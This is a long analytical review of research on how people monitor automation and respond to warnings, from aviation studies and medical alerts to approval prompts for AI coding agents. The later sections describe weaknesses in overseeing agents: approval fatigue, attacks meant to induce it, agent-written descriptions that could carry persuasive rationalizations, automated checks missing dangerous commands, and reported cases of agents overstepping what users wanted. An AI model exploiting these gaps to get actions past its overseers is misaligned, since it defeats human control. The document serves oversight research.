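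The result for breakdowns is less firm than that for routine work. Only about half of the experiments measured it, and its p-value of 0.031 comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only evidence in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would roughly double that figure. Poor performance after a breakdown may also come from rusty skills, as Bainbridge argued, rather than inattention. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss these 18 experiments, doubt that experimental data can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system. Their doubt seems too pessimistic about the direction of the effect, but fair about its size in a real control room.

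A reviewer may also lose focus simply because there is nothing to do for a while. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tried to separate this from the effect of a long session. Twelve volunteers spent about 90 minutes supervising an autopilot on a simplified aircraft display. The autopilot made significant changes to the altitude, speed, heading or flaps, each lasting three seconds. The volunteers had to approve a change if it went in the same direction as the previous one and reject it if it didn't. The wait between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds, and short waits were the most common.

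People responded more slowly after longer waits. The estimated delay was about 0.003 seconds for each extra second of waiting, or roughly a quarter of a second between the shortest wait and the longest. Before a change that followed a long wait, their eyes also moved less and rested longer in one place. Over the 90 minutes of the task, the volunteers blinked more often and for longer, but their responses did not slow down.

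Accuracy averaged 90%, and longer waits had no clear effect on it. However, Ficarella and colleagues left out the trials in which volunteers gave no answer, which made up about a tenth of the changes. A volunteer who had stopped looking would have been especially likely to give no answer, so the analysis excludes some of the cases that matter most. The eye measurements were also little help in predicting individual lapses. At best, they distinguished slow responses from fast ones 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

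### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers usually call the problem in the 1993 experiment complacency. In ordinary speech the word suggests smugness, and older aviation usage partly shared that sense. The NASA incident-coding manual that Parasuraman and colleagues quote defined complacency as a kind of "self-satisfaction". It is more useful to define it by behaviour, as checking automation less than its risk of failure warrants, whatever the reviewer feels about it. Parasuraman and Manzey found three elements common to most definitions: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some standard requires, and performance suffers as a result.

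Automation bias means relying on an automated system's advice, or on its lack of a warning, instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. It can lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. For example, radiologists using software that reads head scans make an error of omission if they miss a bleed because the software did not mark it, and an error of commission if they report a bleed because the software marked a harmless shadow.

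Complacency and automation bias overlap most in errors of omission. A radiologist who trusts an unmarked scan and barely looks at it arguably shows both. Errors of commission are harder to attribute to a lack of checking, because a person can examine the contrary evidence and still follow the machine's advice. Parasuraman and Manzey nevertheless explain both complacency and automation bias largely through attention, noting that people sometimes look at information that contradicts the advice without taking it in.

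Logging which records a reviewer opened would therefore expose only some of these errors. Parasuraman and Manzey also report that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevent automation bias.

### When checking less is the right choice

The definition of complacency refers to the amount of checking that the risk "warrants", but most experiments never establish that amount. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki based an objection on this in 2000.

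A reviewer who is looking at one instrument is not looking at another. Someone who checks a very reliable system as often as an unreliable one wastes attention and will probably miss more elsewhere. The best schedule therefore leaves long gaps between checks of the reliable system, and a failure will eventually happen during one of them, where even an ideal reviewer would miss it. Showing that a reviewer was complacent requires knowing how often they should have looked and how often they did. The 1993 experiment counted the failures that people caught, which does not establish how often they looked or should have looked.

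The participants had also roughly followed their instructions, which were to concentrate on the other two tasks. Automation is used largely to free people for other work. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people tracked the target better when the computer took over one of the other tasks, although such benefits faded with practice. Someone who kept watching the automated task as closely as before would have gained little from the automation.

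Moray and Inagaki also objected to calling behaviour complacent, arguing in a passage that Aerossurance quotes that to do so is to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the real fault may be poor system design.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* supports them in part. It describes a model of the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and applies the model to earlier data. People with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently, but they improved over time. If repeated success had been making them complacent, their monitoring should have become worse. The model also implied that the best checking strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. That may suit a simulation in which each fault lasts a few seconds, but it can hardly be a general rule for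 reviewers.

A less prominent result in the 1992 report is the best reply to Moray and Inagaki. Participants whose automation varied in reliability caught far more failures than the constant-reliability group, yet did no worse at tracking and fuel management. If the constant-reliability group had been saving attention for those two tasks, it should have done better at them. However, with 24 participants, a modest benefit could have gone undetected, and none of the scores measure the effort that close monitoring takes.

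### What a check is worth

The clerk's case shows how to work out the right amount of checking. Suppose three minutes of the clerk's time cost $3, a check catches 80% of wrong payments, and a wrong payment loses the company $500 on average. A check is worth making when:

hit rate × probability of failure × loss > cost of the check

Suppose a check costs $3 and catches 80% of wrong payments, and each wrong payment that gets through loses $500. If one payment in 50 is wrong, a check saves an average of 0.8 × 0.02 × $500, or $8, so the clerk should check every payment. If one in 1,000 is wrong, a check saves only 40 cents on average and isn't worth $3. Over 10,000 payments at that rate, a clerk who checks nothing will let through about ten wrong ones and lose about $5,000. Checking them all would save $4,000 but cost $30,000, so the clerk is right not to check, even though every wrong payment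 gets through.

A payment of $50,000 is worth checking, though, if an error would lose the company the full amount. Even at one error in 1,000, a check saves $40 on average. A clerk who sensibly skips the small payments would be complacent to skip this one too.

Many systems run continuously, and a failure does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. Suppose a check costs k and always finds a failure, failures begin at a rate of λ per hour, and each one does damage of D per hour until someone finds it. If the reviewer checks every T hours and failures are rare, a failure lasts T/2 hours on average. The total cost per hour is:

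k/T + λDT/2

The first part falls as checks become less frequent, and the second part rises. The total is lowest when:

T = √(2k/(λD))

Suppose a check costs $3, the system fails once per 1,000 hours, and a failure does $600 of damage per hour. The reviewer should then check about every 3.2 hours. If the system becomes 100 times as reliable, the best interval grows only tenfold, to about 32 hours. A reviewer should therefore check a more reliable system less often, but not in proportion to the drop in failures. Checking a hundredth as often would be far too little, even though it might feel like a fair adjustment.

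To establish complacency, an investigator needs a record of what the reviewer checked, such as where the reviewer looked or which invoices the reviewer opened. The investigator also needs to estimate how often the system fails, how much harm a failure would do and how much effort checking takes. These estimates should be based on what the reviewer could have known at the time, because a failure that has just happened tends to look more likely than it was. For example, a clerk may understandably check too little if a manager has promised that the software never makes mistakes.

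According to Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones would replace the word "complacency" with an account of how people perceive and tolerate risk. A person may not see a risk, or may see it and accept it.

An experiment could test this more directly by changing the risk. The company could tell its clerks that a software update had made errors ten times as common, or give them larger payments to review, and then count how often they checked. If the clerks checked as often as before, their checking would depend on something other than the risk.

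The calculation also depends on who spends the time and who bears the loss. The clerk spends the three minutes, but the company loses the $500. A clerk whose bonus depends on the number of payments processed may benefit from checking less than would be best for the company. Moray and Inagaki's complaint about blame seems strongest in a case like this, because the company designed the job. The arrangement is even harsher when the loss falls on a stranger.

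### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. One operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reported on its investigation of the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

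The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between treating her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each switch it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not correctly predict that she would cross the car's path. About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second in such situations, because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it hit her. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

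The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone. She looked away from the road for about a third of the trip and looked up about a second before the impact. The Safety Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. This was an error of omission, since the car gave no useful warning and the operator either took its silence as a sign that nothing was wrong or never considered the matter.

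The Uber operator's inattention is hard to defend as a rational response to reliable automation. The chance of a failure in any given minute was small, but a failure could kill someone, and watching the road was her job. She would have had to give up little more than the television show. Attention drift may be only part of the explanation, however, because she chose to play the show on her phone, and Uber prohibited its operators from using phones while driving.

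Not everyone driving a partly automated car watches the road less. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the earlier research as mixed, though some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road.

The Safety Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also said Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash. Months earlier, the company had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, which removed the colleague most likely to notice an operator using a phone. Managers could have checked how closely operators watched the road by reviewing recordings from the cameras pointed at them, but they rarely did. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators and added a system to monitor their attention in real time.

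## Why repeated warnings stop being read

Many systems show alerts so often that people stop reading them. Someone setting up a new computer may click through a dozen boxes in an hour, accepting licence terms, cookie notices and offers to restart, and come to no harm. They may well also click through the next box, even if it warns that a file could steal their passwords.

### Habituation, tiredness and deliberate choice

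Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that recurs without consequence. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a very basic form of learning, which lets an animal ignore things that have never mattered and save its energy for things that might. Researchers have found it in every organism they have studied, including single-celled ones. It is involuntary, and people may not notice it happening.

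In the theory that Vance and colleagues use, a person who sees a warning for the first time forms a mental model of it, then automatically compares each later warning with that model. If the two match, the person relies on the model instead of looking closely, but a mismatch brings attention back. The model also fades during a break from the warnings, so the person's response partly recovers.

Researchers can distinguish habituation from fatigue by showing people something unfamiliar. A habituated person ignores the familiar warning but still reacts to something new, while a tired person responds less to everything. Habituation also differs from habit, an action that has become automatic because it keeps getting results. Someone can have both problems with the same warning box, paying little attention to it and clicking "OK" by reflex because that makes it go away.

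Ignoring a warning can also be a considered decision. An engineer who knows that the office printer's settings page always triggers a browser warning may click through it at once without being careless. Akhawe and Felt (2013) point out in *Alice in Warningland* that a person who clicks through a warning may not have read or understood it, or may have made an informed choice to go on.

Changing a warning's text can show whether people still read it. In 2013, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people a dialog box repeatedly in quick succession to get them used to it, then changed the message. Only 14% immediately recognised the change, according to Vance and colleagues. The rest can hardly have made an informed choice about the new message.

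### Measuring habituation to security warnings

Vance, the psychologist Brock Kirwan, Bonnie Anderson and others have spent years trying to observe habituation directly. They began with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. For *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016), they scanned 25 people in a single session. A related paper's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015), reports a dramatic drop in activity in the brain's visual processing centres after only the second exposure to a warning.

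A single session can't show whether attention recovers overnight, so in the 2018 paper, 15 people each lay in a scanner at the same time every day for five days while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day they saw 20 warnings four times in the same form, and 20 others in four different forms: with a symbol, on a red background, jiggling, or growing. They rated how severe each warning was. The researchers mixed in pictures of ordinary software, including 20 new ones every day, to separate habituation from general fatigue.

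Brain activity and eye movements both showed habituation within each session and across the week. People's eyes came to rest on an image an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Attention partly recovered between days, but not enough to stop the decline. Attention fell more slowly for warnings whose appearance changed.

In the first experiment, participants saw 160 warning screens in half an hour and had nothing to lose by ignoring one. The second experiment in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* was much closer to ordinary life. Each weekday for three weeks, students chose, installed and ranked three Android apps from a store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told participants to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record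 audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and tested them on these rules beforehand.

The analysis covered 102 people, who saw an average of just under five warnings a day. Those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% by the end. The others saw warnings that changed in appearance each time, with a new set of designs every four days, and their rejection rate fell from 87% to 76%.

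In the statistical model, each further warning reduced the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 2.7% with the fixed design and about 1.2% with the changing one. Over the 70 or so warnings a typical participant saw, repeated 2.7% reductions would bring odds of eight to one in favour of rejection down to roughly even.

No app did any harm, so participants might have learned that the warnings were false, which researchers call the "crying wolf" effect. They also had a reason to ignore warnings, because rejecting an app meant finding another one to rank. Vance and colleagues reply that the apps harmed neither group, yet the group with changing warnings did much better. This is a good argument that appearance accounts for the 21-point gap between the groups. It doesn't explain the 11-point fall among people whose warnings kept changing, which could reflect habituation, growing disbelief or a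 wish to finish the task. Three weeks is also too short to show whether people eventually get used to the changes themselves.

### How habituation spreads

People can be habituated to a warning they have never seen, because habituation to one stimulus can carry over to another that resembles it. Psychologists call this generalisation. Software companies unintentionally encourage it by giving their dialog boxes a consistent look.

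Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, tested this with 600 people online. Participants thought they were sorting pictures of Batman on random websites into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a box reported their score, and they had to click "continue". Some people saw a simulated Firefox security message after the first picture, while others saw it after the fifteenth, having already dismissed 14 score boxes.

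Two of the messages, one asking for the user's location and the other for permission to install a browser add-on, looked much like the score box. The odds of agreeing to the location request were 2.6 times as high after the 14 score boxes, equivalent to a rise from about 25% of people to about 46%. The odds for the add-on request roughly doubled, but that result was barely significant on a one-tailed test. The odds did not change significantly for two messages that looked quite different, one about saving a program and the other about opening a spreadsheet with macros.

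To rule out fatigue, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message. People who saw the duck after 14 score boxes moved the mouse no faster than people who saw it first. Participants did move faster when a security message followed the boxes, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation. But the security messages differed in the request as well as the design. Someone busy sorting pictures might readily share their location and still hesitate to save an unknown program. The cleanest test of whether resemblance matters would present the same request in two different designs.

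In a later paper, also called *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) describe two field experiments and one fMRI experiment. They report that a distinct appearance, or a different way of responding, can reduce the spread of habituation from routine notices to security warnings. They also argue that habituation can spread even when a person can consciously tell the two apart. If so, training people to recognise the serious warnings won't be enough. Approval prompts from AI agents are an extreme case, since harmless and dangerous ones often share the same design.

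### What browser redesigns achieved

By 2013, laboratory studies had convinced many security experts that users ignored almost every warning. Akhawe and Felt checked this against more than 25 million warnings shown during normal browsing in Chrome and Firefox that May and June. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, and about a fifth of Chrome's. The rates were higher for SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm that a supposedly secure connection is private. Users clicked through 70% of these in Chrome and 33% in Firefox.

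Some of that gap arose because Firefox saved a user's decision to accept a site, while Chrome at the time showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who turns back from one suspicious site and visits another nine times. That user would click through one of two warnings (50%) in Firefox but nine of ten (90%) in Chrome, despite making the same choices about which sites to visit.

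The timing data lean more towards habituation. Chrome users clicked through half of the most common type of SSL warning within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for a rarer type. Akhawe and Felt read this as a sign of warning fatigue. People may also have clicked through the common type faster because they kept seeing it on the same sites, where they had already decided what to do.

Google then redesigned the SSL warning. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) tested simpler wording and a layout that steered people towards safety, with a bright blue button for going back and the link for continuing hidden behind the word "Advanced". In the test, 31% of users turned back at the old warning, 32% when only the wording changed, and 58% when the layout changed too. After the release, the share who turned back rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months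 later.

That is a large and lasting improvement, but it came almost entirely from the layout. In a separate survey, 49% of people who read the new text picked the correct threat from two options, no better than guessing. The redesign seems to have worked largely by making the safe choice easier for people who weren't reading. Felt and colleagues also couldn't tell which warnings involved real attacks, so some of the extra people who turned back were avoiding harmless sites. The steady 61% isn't evidence that the design resists habituation either, because most users saw at most one such warning a month.

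Google's more recent changes limit how often people see a warning. In October 2026, Chrome began by default to ask all users for permission before opening a site over an unencrypted connection (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*). Warning on every such connection would interrupt about one page visit in 50 (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025, *HTTPS by default*), so Chrome exempts private networks. It also doesn't keep warning people about sites they have approved (Oberoi, 2026, *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact*). In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. This should slow habituation, though the trial figures don't show how many people heeded the warnings.

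### Overrides in medicine

Hospitals and clinics have an older version of the same problem. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. Unless the alert blocks the order, the doctor can override it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly et al., 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46% to 96%.

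People often cite such figures as proof of "alert fatigue". Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for it in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, a study of clinical software. The first was overload, in which clinicians have too much to sort through, and the second was desensitisation, which is essentially habituation. They used the records of 112 primary care clinicians from January 2010 to June 2013, which covered drug alerts and reminders about recommended care.

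Each additional reminder during a patient's visit made clinicians 30% less likely to accept a reminder. About a third of reminders were repeats for the same patient within the same year, and acceptance fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference.

Ancker and colleagues found no decline over time in how often clinicians accepted a newly introduced reminder. If clinicians were becoming desensitised, acceptance should have started high and then fallen. Clinicians can also ignore repeated reminders for good reason. A doctor who has already discussed a flu vaccine with a patient who refused it, for example, has little reason to act on the fourth reminder.

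This finding can be reconciled with the app-store experiment, which it seems to contradict. A new reminder looks much like the thousands that came before it. If habituation spreads between similar messages, clinicians may have ignored the new one from its first day, so there would be no early peak followed by a decline. This explanation is speculative, and the study can't confirm it. A clinic could test it by introducing the same reminder in both the usual format and an unfamiliar one.

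### What an override rate can't show

A high override rate, like Claude Code's 97% approval rate, may simply mean that most cases are harmless. If a system produces 1,000 alerts and only 20 matter, a doctor who judged every alert correctly would override 98% of them.

Two doctors with the same override rate can also differ greatly in how safely they work:

| | Attentive doctor | Inattentive doctor |
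|---|---|---|
| Important alerts accepted | 18 | 2 |
| Important alerts overridden | 2 | 18 |
| Unimportant alerts accepted | 22 | 38 |
| Unimportant alerts overridden | 958 | 942 |
| Override rate | 96% | 96% |
| Share of overrides that were correct | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| Share of important alerts accepted | 90% | 10% |

Asking pharmacists to judge whether a sample of overrides was correct barely improves on the override rate here, because both doctors score above 98%. A random sample of 100 overrides would contain about two dangerous ones from the inattentive doctor and probably none from the attentive one. The pharmacists need to find the alerts that mattered first, then look up what each doctor did with them.

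Real alerts are often less lopsided than this, and then it is more informative to judge whether the overrides were appropriate. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) covers 157,483 alerts. Doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of kidney-related alerts. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. The override rates alone would have made the two kinds of alert seem equally troublesome.

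In *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit* (2018), Wong, Amato and colleagues judged that 82% of 2,448 overrides of medication alerts were appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

Even a wrong override doesn't prove inattention. The doctor may have read the alert carefully but misjudged the risk, or not known that the patient's kidneys were failing. Before blaming habituation, an investigator would want to know whether the doctor looked at the alert, for how long, and whether the same doctor handled similar alerts better when they were new or looked different. A typed reason for the override is weak evidence of attention, since people can enter one without thinking, much as Bainbridge's operators could copy down dial readings.

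The reviewers who judge the overrides should also decide which alerts mattered before they learn what the doctor did or how the patient fared. Otherwise they may excuse a reckless override because the patient was lucky.

### When a group accepts a crossed boundary

Sometimes people read every warning and still carry on. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, is the best-known account of how this happens. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed it.

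The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings at all. Engineers first found such damage after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. They investigated, concluded that the ring had enough material to spare, and recommended flying again. More damage followed on later flights, and Vaughan describes the same cycle each time: a sign of danger, an official acknowledgement of greater risk, a review of the evidence, an official decision to accept the risk, and another launch. Tests had shown that a ring could still seal after losing more material than any flight had removed. The engineers came to expect damage they had once considered outside the limits, and they kept widening those limits based on their own experience.

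Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In 1985, after unusually severe damage, NASA placed a formal launch restriction on the joint, then waived the restriction for every flight that followed. The day before the disaster, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in the cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's own managers overruled them. Vaughan argues that most of the people involved were following the rules as they understood them and did not think they were recklessly risking lives.

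Relaxing a limit can be reasonable, because the first limit may have been a guess and engineers often learn that a part is tougher than they assumed. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, explained why this reasoning didn't apply to the shuttle's O-rings. The rings weren't supposed to erode, so erosion was a clue that something was wrong, and surviving it did not demonstrate a margin of safety. A team that wants to relax a limit should be able to explain why the limit was there and what finding would make them restore it.

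The shuttle engineers examined the damaged rings, ran tests and wrote reports, but their standard for acceptable risk shifted. They were still paying attention, so this was not habituation in the psychological sense. Habituation happens in one person and partly wears off overnight, whereas a group's accepted level of risk persists in its documents and customs, and new members learn it from their colleagues. A new reviewer may therefore notice what a habituated one misses, but soon adopt the group's standard.

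Reflexive dismissal of warnings can occur alongside a workplace norm of ignoring them. On a hospital ward, doctors may dismiss kidney alerts by reflex, and senior staff may also tell newcomers that nobody bothers with them. A redesigned alert might get the doctors to read it again, but they would still override it as long as the ward regarded that as normal practice.

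## How people approve the actions of AI agents

Unlike browser and prescribing warnings, which appear only when something may be wrong, an AI agent's approval prompts also appear before routine actions. A developer may have to answer hundreds of them in a day.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, consider approval fatigue a core weakness of asking people to approve an agent's actions. Researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to cause this fatigue.

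### What a prompt shows and what each answer does

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code includes a typical prompt. It has the heading "Bash command" (Bash is the program that runs typed commands), a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself ("npm test") and four possible answers.

| Answer | What happens |
|---|---|
| Yes | The command runs once. |
| Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test * | The command runs. From then on, any command in the project that starts with "npm test" runs without a prompt. |
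| Yes, and switch to auto mode | The command runs. An automated check reviews later actions instead of the user. |
| No | The command doesn't run, and the agent stops working unless the user adds a comment. |

The second answer extends furthest beyond the command on the screen, because Claude Code permanently saves the rule and applies it to future sessions anywhere in the same project. Permission to edit files, by contrast, lasts only until the session ends. If the agent has chained several commands together, one click can save up to five rules. The user is also approving commands that the agent hasn't written yet. For example, a rule allowing "npm test" still applies after somebody changes what the project runs as its tests.

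Users can also misunderstand what their comments do. When someone answers "Yes" and attaches a note, Claude Code runs the command before passing on the note. A user who types "yes, but leave the backups alone" has therefore approved the command as it stands. To change what the agent does, the user has to answer "No" and explain why.

An approval prompt shows the command an agent wants to run, but the user has to work out its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents mishandling files, found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. One example is "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. Other commands are too long for most readers to follow. Hightower (2026), who writes about AI coding tools, describes eight-line commands that look like "line noise". To judge such a command properly, a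 developer may need to open a script, check which database the settings point to and find out who else uses it, so even an attentive developer who reads only the prompt could miss the danger.

The description is the only part of an approval request in plain English, so a busy user may well rely on it. But the agent supplies the description, and it could be wrong. Human reviewers see these descriptions, but Anthropic's article on how it built auto mode explains that the automated check doesn't, because the agent "could generate persuasive rationalizations" for a bad action.

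### The August 2026 experiment

In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of its swapped-prompt experiment. The 1,053 paid testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. When the dangerous command appeared, 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

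Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 commands that the check allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A system that blocked a command whenever either the tester or the check objected would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. The check alone stopped 89.0%, so the testers added 0.6 percentage points.

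The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, where a second opinion would have been most useful. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Presumably some commands looked less alarming and got past both the testers and the check. The 0.6 points measure what people add when they have to review everything, and someone who saw only a few doubtful commands a day might add more.

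The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check performed equally well throughout.

This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in people supervising AI agents, but fatigue within the session can't account for most of the misses, because testers approved 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may already have had a habit of ignoring warnings, since people who have dismissed thousands of similar dialog boxes can ignore a new one from the start. They may also not have understood the commands, or not have cared what happened in a test environment.

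Something other than fatigue may explain the decline. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so nobody had both an early score and a late one. The people who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the other testers at the start.

Suppose that 17 of every 100 testers read every prompt and always refuse the dangerous one, while the other 83 never read any. Reading takes time, so the readers are less likely to reach a 50th prompt. If they are about a quarter as likely as the others to reach it, they will make up only about 5% of the testers who do. The refusal rate then falls from 17% to about 5%, even though nobody's attention has drifted.

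Readers would have to be much slower for this to explain the whole decline, so it probably explains only part of it. Anthropic could test this by randomly choosing which prompt to replace, then comparing early and late replacements only among testers who got through at least 50 prompts.

If the decline is real, the testers' answers to harmless prompts would help to explain it. Suppose they refused 3% of harmless commands early in the session. If they became more reluctant to refuse anything but could still tell harmless commands from dangerous ones equally well, they should refuse about 0.5% of harmless commands by the time they refuse 5% of dangerous ones. If they instead read fewer of the prompts, both rates should fall in the same proportion, which would leave the harmless one at about 0.9%. On these assumptions, a weaker ability to tell the two apart could not be the only cause, because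 even testers who had lost that ability completely would refuse about 8% of both, more than the 5%, if their criterion for refusing stayed the same.

### How far the result applies

The testers had little reason to protect their working environment. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 82% said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Developers protecting their own company's data would probably refuse more than 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful.

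Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make its own check the default. This interest doesn't make the counts wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to repeat the study.

Anthropic's earlier tests were less favorable to the check, which missed 17% of the 52 real cases the company had collected of an agent overstepping what the user wanted. Some of these cases were found because an employee had refused the action, so people working on their own projects do catch some of them. Anthropic concluded that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, switching to the check is "arguably a regression". The August experiment suggests that few people review that carefully, but some may.

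The day after the experiment came out, the programmer Simon Willison accepted on his blog that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that the check was better than constant approval. But he noted that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads.

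In an independent experiment by Yan (2026), reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions, such as reading the user's private messages, went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse every action refused 59.6% of the actions that went too far, over four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment.

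Yan's participants had several advantages. They answered only 18 prompts, averaged about eight seconds on each, and read plain-language descriptions. Problems were also common, appearing in seven of the 18 prompts, while the testers in Anthropic's experiment saw one dangerous command in a whole session.

Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much the rarity of harmful actions could matter. Yan's participants approved 94.1% of the actions that the task required, so their false-alarm rate was 5.9%. Combined with their hit rate of 59.6%, this gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8. If only one action in 50 were harmful, a reviewer with the same d′ who tried to make as few mistakes as possible would catch about 11% of the harmful actions. Rarity could therefore produce a hit rate as low as the testers' without any fatigue.

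However, people seldom adjust to rarity that fully, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to recognise than an assistant doing more than it was asked. Some of the approvals in Yan's experiment were hardly mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

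### What developers say they do

In Salerno and colleagues' survey of people who use AI agents at work, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

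Many respondents believed they could adjust their attention to the risk. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This strategy is sensible, but it works only if people read enough of each prompt to notice that it involves, for example, a deletion, and someone who clicks by reflex won't read that much.

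*From Delegation to Action Approval* asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of these developers, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the proportion ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. They may be more careful people, or they may have learned to look for an action's effects.

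Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one. The gap remained after accounting for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy users with complicated projects may both hear about more problems and have more prompts to get through, in ways that a survey can't fully measure. Learning about a leak seems unlikely to make people careless.

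The survey relies on people's accounts of their own habits, and approving a familiar command without much thought can be reasonable. It doesn't show that scrutiny declines as prompts accumulate. The researchers leave that hypothesis for others to test, so Anthropic's experiment is the main evidence for it.

### Approval rates and standing permissions

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in an earlier article. The increase could mean that people have become less careful, that the agent has become more reliable, or that different people now see the prompts.

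A 97% approval rate looks less damning beside OpenAI's data on its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical 10,000 actions by agents inside the company. The agents took 9,280 of them within a sandbox, a restricted area where they can work freely. The other 720 would have interrupted a person for approval. OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 713 of those and refused seven.

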